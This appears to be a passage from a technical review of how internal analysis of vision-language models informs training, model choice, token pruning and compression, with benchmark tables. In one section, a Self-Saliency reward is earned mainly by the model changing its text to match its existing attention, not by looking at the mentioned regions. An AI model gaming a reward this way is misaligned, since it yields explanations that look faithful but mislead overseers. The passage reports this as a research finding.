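| MathVerse | 34.4 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| MathVista | 73.5 | 71.8 | 70.4 |
| MME (out of 2,800) | 2,375.9 | 2,376.1 | 2,355.1 |
| MMK12 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.4 | 48.6 | 48.4 |
| MMStar | 64.0 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.5 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| VisuLogic | 26.6 | 24.8 | 24.4 |
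| V* | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Several of these differences are smaller than their sampling error, but the 7.5-point drop on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, is larger. Most of that drop occurred even without the saliency reward, so the reward wasn't the main cause, but it didn't reverse the drop either. The POPE score hardly changed from the original (88.8 to 88.9). A developer who mainly wants fewer hallucinations would have little reason to use this training.

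The saliency reward helped most where the answer depends on a visual detail. Adding it to training raised the score on SalBench, which asks what stands out in an image, from 59.8 to 64.7. It also raised the score on V*, which requires finding small objects in large pictures, by 3.1 points, though the original model still scored higher. The MathVision score rose from 37.5 to 41.5, which surprised the researchers because Grounding-DINO learned mostly from natural images and should be less reliable on diagrams.

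### Attention to the edges of the image

Berger and colleagues also measured where VLMs attend, using 1,800 questions from Visual-CoT. They divided the share of attention that a set of patches received by the share of the image it covered, so a value of 1 means that the patches received attention in proportion to their area. The last column shows how often the human boxes covered each part of the image.

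| Part of the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Nemotron-Omni | Human boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost patches | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| All other patches | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Most favoured patch | 6.64 (top left) | 2.29 (bottom left) | 7.79 (top right) | 3.86 (top right) | 1.87 (not on the border) |

All four models favoured the border, with the strongest attention in a corner, while people mostly marked regions nearer the centre. A bright corner in an attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model found something relevant there. The bias also makes overlap scores easy to raise, because moving attention inwards brings more of it into the regions people marked. This makes the central-rectangle control useful, since it rewarded attention to the middle of every picture and the answers didn't improve.

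The border bias also affects the Self-Saliency score. Suppose attention averages 0.02 in the mentioned region and peaks at 0.10 in a corner, so φ is 0.2. Halving the corner's attention doubles φ, even if attention to the region stays the same. After training, the two selected heads shifted attention away from the corners, but mostly to other parts of the border and less to the centre. Dividing by the average attention instead of the peak gave a mean score of 63.2, slightly below the score from training without any saliency reward. The method's success thus depends on dividing by the peak, which has little to do with looking at the right object.

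### Changing the text to suit the attention

A model can earn the Self-Saliency reward either by attending to what it mentions or by mentioning what it already attends to. To see which happened, the researchers compared the model before and after training on 100 held-out questions. Its responses fell from 230 to 150 tokens on average and referred to larger regions of the image.

Berger and colleagues then ran both versions of the model on the same 200 pieces of reasoning, so that differences in wording couldn't affect the result. In the two heads used for the reward, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was 46.2% both before and after training. Averaged over all heads in layer 22, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. They conclude that training mainly changed the text to fit the model's existing attention patterns.

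Given this result, the benchmark gain may have come from discouraging long reasoning or claims about objects that a detector can't locate in the image, rather than from improving the model's attention. Scoring each step against the attention map of a different question would test this, because it would still reward text about large, easily located objects but would remove the link to the model's own attention.

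An explanation that matches the model's attention map could be easier to check. But a model can produce this match by describing whatever regions it already attends to, including ones that didn't influence the answer. Self-Saliency slightly improved answers on average, but it is unknown whether the reasoning became more faithful, because the researchers didn't alter the regions it mentioned to see if the answers changed.

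### Choosing regions by their effect on the answer

Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, use such alterations to create the training targets. Their method, CSGR, labels a region as important if changing it makes other VLMs, which act as judges, less likely to give the correct answer:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into objects and other regions, about seven on average.
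2. An image generator repaints each region in turn with content meant to make the correct answer false.
3. A judge answers the question repeatedly about each altered picture. CSGR selects the region that most reduces the share of correct answers.
4. It keeps this region altered and repeats the search until no other region has a large enough effect.
5. It keeps only the regions that both judges selected, and checks that altering them together still affects both.

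The judges were Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. From 5,000 questions in NaturalBench, a benchmark of natural images that VLMs find difficult, the method produced 2,019 labels. The researchers compared them with boxes from three other models for the same questions, and trained with each set of labels in three ways. Attention steering adds the squared difference between the last layer's attention and the label to the ordinary loss. Latent visual reasoning (LVR) trains the model to produce intermediate vectors that resemble the image tokens in the region. VisCoT trains it to predict a box, crop the picture to that box and look again. (VisCoT is also the name of a model that supplied one set of boxes.)

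The table gives accuracy after plain fine-tuning and the change in percentage points from adding each set of labels, averaged over three training runs. MMVP, POPE and BLINK test the model on questions from outside the training data.

| Training and labels | NaturalBench | MMVP | POPE | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention steering:** plain | 82.3% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| VisCoT boxes | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
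| Qwen3-VL-235B boxes | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| MOLMO2 boxes | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| CSGR | +3.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| **LVR:** plain | 79.6% | 71.4% | 87.4% | 69.5% |
| VisCoT boxes | −3.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B boxes | −3.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| MOLMO2 boxes | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| CSGR | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| **VisCoT:** plain | 74.6% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 46.7% |
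| VisCoT boxes | −1.7 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B boxes | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| MOLMO2 boxes | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| CSGR | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

CSGR improved every score, although most gains were small. The other labels lowered accuracy in 28 of 36 comparisons, so it isn't safe to add plausible-looking boxes to training by default, even when they come from a much larger model.

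Attention steering with CSGR labels also worked in two further tests. On SeedBench, another set of visual questions, plain fine-tuning reached 81.6%, MOLMO2 boxes 82.8% and CSGR 84.3%. On NaturalBench, Gemma 3 4B scored 74.3% with plain fine-tuning and 77.8% with CSGR. Gemma belongs to a different model family from the judges, so the labels can help models outside that family. Both tests measured only answers, and Jojic and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models' heat maps had become more faithful.

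The labels show what the judges relied on, which can differ from both the real evidence and what the trained model uses. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, CSGR may mark only the object. For counting questions, it may mark the background, because the image generator can change the count by painting extra objects there. CSGR also found no acceptable region for about 60% of the questions. In a trial on 100 questions, requiring a majority of five judges instead of agreement between two raised the number labelled from 45 to 71.

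It is also unclear how much the interventions contributed to CSGR's advantage over other labels. CSGR marks the outlines of objects, while its competitors supply rectangles. On 50 questions, CSGR's labels had an average overlap of 74% with regions that people marked, compared with 63% for MOLMO2, 38% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 20% for VisCoT. All 50 were questions that CSGR had managed to label, which favours it, but the ranking roughly matches how well each set of labels worked in training. The benefit may therefore have come from accurate outlines, regardless of how they were chosen. Asking a VLM to pick the relevant outlines from the same segmentation, without altering the image, would test this with far fewer model calls than the average of 47 per picture that CSGR needed.

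## Deciding what to train, add or compress

Internal analysis can also inform decisions about a whole model, such as which data to collect, which language model to build on, and which image tokens or weights to remove to save computation. Training runs are expensive, so even a rough analysis could save more than it costs, but it is useful only if it leads to a better choice than a routine or random one.

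### Teaching a model to count

VLMs miscount objects even in simple pictures. In *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in 76.1% of images showing up to ten black dots on a white background, but in only 53.7% of images showing small coloured polygons.

To find where the model counts, the researchers made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, and copied internal states from one image's run into the other's. In early layers, copying the image tokens changed the answer. From layer 15 of 28, this effect dropped sharply, and copying the last token of the prompt began to change the answer instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Information about the number therefore seems to pass from the image tokens to the text tokens between about layers 15 and 22.

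They then copied the output of one attention head at a time. For 43 of the 784 heads, this shifted the logits towards the other image's number by more than a small threshold. A variant of the logit lens, applied to single heads, suggested that some of these heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and output number words. Others, such as three influential heads in layer 26, seemed to mostly gather number information that earlier layers had already passed to the text.

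Che and colleagues used these findings in a training procedure with three parts:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 generated images of dots and polygons.
2. They added a loss that pulls attention towards the centres of the objects. They applied it in layers 2 and 18 to 22, where the analysis had found many heads that read the image.
3. They sharpened the attention of the selected heads by multiplying their scores before the softmax.

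The table adds one part at a time. The last column averages three benchmarks of general visual reasoning (MMMU, RealWorldQA and MathVista).

| Training | Realistic generated images | Photographs (PixMo-Count) | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.8% | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| With attention loss | 82.3% | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| With head tuning | 84.8% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

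Plain fine-tuning, which needs no internal analysis, produced 56% of the gain on realistic images, 54% on photographs and about two thirds on the general benchmarks. The analysis can therefore account for at most 44%, 46% and about a third of these gains, respectively.

Its real share is probably smaller, because the attention loss also uses the exact position of every object, which reveals the count, as KLAL's target maps did for line crossings. The analysis contributed only the choice of layers. In an appendix, Che and colleagues apply the loss to one layer at a time and report that the layers they identified consistently improved the general benchmarks. The analysis deserves credit only if those layers also do better than the others. The study reports no control that sharpens random heads.

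The evidence for head tuning is especially weak. Its 2.5 points on realistic images amount to four or five of the 180 test images. The published formula multiplies the attention scores of head h by

β_h = α γ_h

where γ_h is the head's importance score and α is 1.2. The highest importance score listed is 0.80, which gives β = 0.96. Multiplying by less than 1 spreads attention out instead of sharpening it, so the researchers presumably rescaled the scores first. The general results for this step also match those of a variant that amplifies the heads' outputs as well, which means that the last row may combine two changes.

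There is better evidence for choosing counting as the training task. The same model, trained as a control to name the colour or shape of a single polygon, learned to do so almost perfectly, but its average on the general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points, whereas plain fine-tuning on counting had raised it by 1.0. The control used fewer images (4,960) and slightly different training settings, so it isn't an exact match.

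The difference may be due to how many important heads each training task shares with reasoning tasks. Che and colleagues found the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks by replacing each head's output with its average. Counting shared more than a third of these heads with tasks that require reasoning, while naming colours shared very few. If such overlap reliably predicted which simple training task would improve a harder one, developers could use it to choose data before training, but two training tasks are too few to establish that it does.

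Qwen3-VL-8B also improved on images unlike those it was trained on. After training on pictures of one to ten objects, it improved from 35.0% to 48.2% on pictures of 11 to 20 dots. This result is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show which part was responsible.

### What reinforcement learning changes

When a developer trains a VLM to act, for instance to move through a maze, training may improve its image encoder or the way its language model uses the image. Knowing which improves could help the developer decide which part to train. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* examined this in four environments: a frozen lake with holes, a card game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and navigation through simulated rooms.

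Reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B as an agent, for example raising its success rate on the frozen lake from 15.6% to 78.1%. To separate seeing from planning, the researchers asked simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a map contained. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points, although the model had been rewarded only for its actions. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment brought no such improvement.

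The researchers trained probes at 11 points during the model's training to answer the same questions from its internal states. For the frozen lake, probe accuracy on the encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 91.7% in the middle of the language model and from 80.6% to 85.6% at the last layer. The pattern was similar for Sokoban and for a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

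The flat line for the encoder is weak evidence that training didn't improve it. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, but before training, a probe could count holes more accurately from the language model (80.6%) than from the encoder (about 67%). The encoder probe must therefore have missed some information, and it could also have missed an improvement. In the card game, the encoder probe was nearly perfect from the start, so it had little room to rise. Repeating the training with a frozen encoder would be a more direct test. If the agent did just as well, the developer could skip training the encoder.

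The researchers then looked for the cause in the model's attention, which shifted slightly from text to image during training. To test whether such a shift improves answers, they added a constant λ to the original model's attention score for every image token before the softmax. This multiplies the weight of each image token, relative to each text token, by e^λ. If the image receives 20% of a head's attention, λ = 0.5 raises its share to about 29%. The table shows the accuracy of the original model's answers with λ added in different places.

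| Constant added to | Frozen lake | Card game | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Image tokens, later layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Image tokens, early layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| Image tokens, all layers | 33.9% | 82.2% | 26.4% | 80.6% |
| Text tokens, later layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |
| All prompt tokens, later layers | 30.6% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 78.9% |

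Favouring the image in the later layers helped in all four environments, while favouring the text helped in none. These controls broadly support the diagnosis, but most of the gains are small. In the card game, the improvement is two answers out of 180.

The last row gives an idea of how much scores can move for other reasons. Adding the same constant to every prompt token leaves the tokens' relative weights unchanged, so it can't affect the first word of an answer and can only weaken attention to words the model has already written. Accuracy on the frozen lake still rose by 1.7 points.

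The added constant is also much stronger than the shift it is meant to imitate. By the researchers' figures, reinforcement learning raised the attention to an average image token, relative to an average text token, by about 7%. The smallest non-zero constant they considered, 0.25, raises it by 28% in each affected head. The experiment shows that more attention to the image can improve these answers, but not that the small shift during training caused the gain.

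A learned constant may be enough for a developer who only needs better answers to such questions. Training only the constant on example questions raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the frozen lake from 42.2% to 53.3%. Reinforcement learning reached 51.9%, though without training on any of these questions. The constant doesn't teach the model to plan, and the researchers don't present it as a substitute for training an agent.

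### Choosing a language model to build on

Developers usually build a generative VLM by training an existing language model further with images. This can damage the model's ability to work with text. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares language models extracted from released VLMs with their text-only counterparts. The extracted models retained their knowledge well but were worse at tasks with strict rules for the answer. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as "use no commas", the language model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.6 points below its counterpart.

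A version of the same language model that its developers had trained further on text alone scored exactly the same on IFEval as the original, so further training by itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

Choi and colleagues propose that training with images disrupts the attention sink. Many heads in a language model put most of their attention on one early token, which takes up attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words. The researchers measure the sink before any training with images:

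S = median of log(a / (1 − a))

Here a is the share of attention on a head's most attended token, and the median covers heads and text positions in roughly the last ten layers. S is 0 if a typical head puts 50% of its attention on one token, and about 2.3 if it puts 91% there. Measuring S takes 15 short prompts and about eight seconds on one graphics card.

| VLM | Text-only counterpart | S before training | Change on IFEval | Change on GSM8K (mathematics) |
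|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | 1.44 | −7.9 | −11.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | −8.9 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.18 | −9.6 | −14.3 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B | 0.24 | −18.7 | −42.7 |

The ranking is almost perfect, but these six VLMs involve only four language models. In a larger set of 17 VLMs, the rank correlation between S and the change on IFEval was still 0.88. The much simpler rule of choosing a Qwen3 model separates large losses from small ones nearly as well as S does. The six VLMs built on Qwen3 models lost at most 5.4 points, and the other 11 lost at least 5.2.

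S contains information beyond that rule, since the published figures still give a rank correlation of about 0.8 among the 11 VLMs not built on Qwen3. But S can't predict the effect of a particular training procedure. Ovis2-8B, another VLM based on Qwen2.5-7B, lost 17.9 points, about twice as much as the two in the table.

The evidence that a disrupted sink causes the loss is weaker than the evidence that S predicts it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model with images and a copy of it with text. S fell from 0.41 to 0.20 in the image run and stayed at about 0.6 in the text run, as the theory predicts. But most of the IFEval loss in the image run came before S declined, and the score then partly recovered while S kept falling. Within each released VLM, attention to the first token was also nearly the same for prompts the model passed and prompts it failed.

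Two attempted repairs failed. Qwen3 models rescale the query and key vectors of every head to a standard size, which should make the sink less sensitive to changes in the weights. When Choi and colleagues added this step to a finished Qwen2.5 model and then trained it with images, the model scored 11 on IFEval at the first check, compared with 59.9 for the original language model. It scored lower than an unmodified copy throughout training. Blending the weights of finished VLMs with those of their text-only counterparts didn't restore the lost ability either.

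The analysis is therefore more useful for choosing a language model than for repairing one. If a developer is committed to a model with a low S, one existing remedy is to mix text-only examples into the training data. The developer could use S to help decide when the extra text is worth including, but nobody has yet compared this approach with adding text to every training run.

### Adding a second image encoder

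In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early architectural change based on a diagnosis. They searched for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP's encoder represents as nearly identical. To find them, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, which represents the two images differently. VLMs built on CLIP often couldn't answer questions about these differences. The pairs became MMVP, one of the benchmarks that Jojic and colleagues later used to test their region labels.

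The researchers then gave the language model features from both encoders. Averaging them improved answers about the difficult pairs but made the model worse at following instructions. Interleaving the tokens from the two encoders largely avoided this problem. In this case the diagnosis suggested a specific component to add, DINOv2. To show that the improvement depended on DINOv2 and not just on having extra visual features, a developer would compare it with another second encoder that produces as many tokens.

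Later work narrowed the diagnosis. Fu and colleagues found that VLMs can fail at visual tasks even when their encoder's features are good enough to solve them. A second encoder can't fix that kind of failure. Qwen3-VL, a later model, has only one image encoder.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much internal analysis influences such designs. Che and colleagues mention that Qwen3-VL received additional counting data, but a poor benchmark score could just as easily have prompted that decision. According to Choi and colleagues, query and key vectors were rescaled to stabilize training, so any protection of text abilities was a side benefit. The studies of counting, attention sinks and encoders all examined models after their release, so they show what developers could learn from such analysis but not how developers have used it.

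### Dropping image tokens

An image can take up hundreds or thousands of tokens, and most of the computation goes into processing them. FastV (2024), which requires no training, uses attention as an explanation of which image tokens matter. After the second layer of the language model, it ranks them by the attention they receive from the last text token and discards the lowest-ranked ones.

*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared FastV with two methods that use no explanation: keeping random tokens and averaging groups of tokens (pooling). It also tested SparseVLM, which relies on attention from selected words in the question. The table shows how much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on eight benchmarks remained with 144 or 64 of its 576 image tokens.

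| Method | 144 tokens kept | 64 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV within windows | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV reversed (lowest attention kept) | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Random selection beat FastV, which keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention, by 5 points with 144 tokens and by 11 with 64. Attention was still informative, since keeping the tokens with the least attention was much worse than keeping those with the most. But FastV tended to keep tokens late in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the picture, and left other areas poorly covered.

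The windowed version tests this explanation by dividing the sequence of image tokens into windows and keeping the same number from each, so attention decides only which tokens to keep within a window. Windowing closed most of the gap between FastV and random selection, which supports the diagnosis of position bias. But FastV still didn't beat random selection, so even after correcting for position, attention was on average no better than chance at choosing tokens.

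Attention to the question helps on some tasks, which the average does not show. On TextVQA, where the answer may be a few letters in a large photograph, SparseVLM scored 51.8% with 64 tokens, compared with 48.2% for random selection. SparseVLM also did better when the model had to check an image for a named object (81.3% against 75.2%). No method was acceptable at drawing a box around a described object. With 78% of the tokens removed, random selection retained 23% of the original performance, FastV 19% and SparseVLM 5%.

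Attention scores inside the image encoder are also an incomplete measure of a token's importance. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) compared groups of tokens with nearly the same average attention but different uncertainty in those scores, and the groups still differed in their effect on LLaVA-1.5's performance.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, replaced attention with an intervention. For image token k at layer i, they measured

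I_i(k) = p(correct answer | only token k kept) − p(correct answer | no image tokens kept)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 without the image and 0.45 with one token from the fruit, that token's information is the difference, 0.15. In early layers of LLaVA-1.5, tokens from important objects scored high and background tokens scored low. By layer 16, nearly all scores were close to zero.

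Even if every image token scores near zero on its own, the model could still need several of them together, so the researchers removed all image tokens at once. On MME's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as before when they removed the tokens at layer 16. On TextVQA, it did so only when they kept the tokens until about layer 24. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best layer for removing them was about 20 on general questions and 27 on questions about text in images. This fits the counting study, in which the image tokens had lost most of the information about the number by the early twenties.

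These findings explain why sophisticated methods do no better than random selection in deep layers. Once the later layers no longer need the image tokens, it doesn't matter which ones remain. In shallow layers, most methods kept more informative tokens than random selection did. Methods that keep a varied set of tokens did better there than those based on attention, perhaps because the tokens that receive the most attention often duplicate one another.

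Based on this analysis, Wu and colleagues recommend using an existing method to remove tokens in early layers and removing them at random in deep ones. With DivPrune, a method that keeps varied tokens, this retained 96.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance while removing half of the image tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, adding random removal to DivPrune raised accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 54.6% to 61.3%. Part of this benefit probably comes from delaying some of the removal until the model has used the tokens. The analysis shows when tokens can be removed, but it gives no reason to prefer one token over another in deep layers.

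In the study, removing the 75% of tokens with the least information at layer 10 improved LLaVA-1.5's performance on MME by 27.8%. This confirms that the information score measures something relevant, but it doesn't show that users could get the same improvement. The score depends on the probability of the correct answer, so the selection favours tokens that push the model towards that answer, and a developer can't compute the score for a new question.

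### Compressing the weights

Compressing a model's weights saves memory, and internal analysis might show which method does the least damage or which parts to spare. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared two methods. Wanda removes individual weights that have little influence on typical inputs, scoring each by its size times the strength of the input it multiplies:

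score = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Quantizing the image encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B to 4 bits lowered accuracy on GQA from 54.1% to 51.8%. Using the pruning method Wanda to remove half of the weights instead lowered it to 47.5%.

Two internal measurements gave conflicting evidence about which compression method did more damage. Activation patching suggested that Wanda preserved the model's structure better than quantization, because it changed the importance ranking of components less, especially among the least important ones. The researchers then trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on the original and compressed models together. Wanda again kept more features in common with the original (92% against 76%), but the directions of those shared features changed more, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.73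 for quantization.

A developer who looked only at the components would have chosen Wanda, the method that lost more accuracy. The features may explain the loss, but they came from a dataset of 672 examples, and more than half of the features in Wanda's autoencoders were never active. Ordinary accuracy tests would already lead a developer to choose quantization, which also saves more memory. Storing 16-bit weights in 4 bits saves about three quarters of the memory, while removing half of the weights saves at most half.

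The study used safety to test whether analysis can identify which parts of a model to spare from compression. The researchers gave 420 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless version, to LLaVA-1.6-13B. Before compression, the model refused 39.0% of the harmful requests. Quantization lowered this to 33.9%. With half of its weights removed, the model coherently refused 22.0%, and another 22.0% of its responses were incoherent.

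The researchers used activation patching to rank the model's components by their influence on refusals. They then removed half of the weights in chosen components only.

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most important for refusals | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 random components (average of ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| The 51 other components | 27.7% | 12.6% |

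Pruning the components that patching singled out did no more harm than pruning random ones. The projector had the highest patching score, but pruning it caused a drop of only 3.2 points. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on many components, so others can make up for partial damage to a few.

The last row is closest to the decision a developer would face, because everything except the 30 important components was pruned. Refusals remained more common than after pruning the whole model, but sparing any 30 components might have had the same effect. Sparing 30 random components would show whether the patching scores help in choosing which ones to spare.
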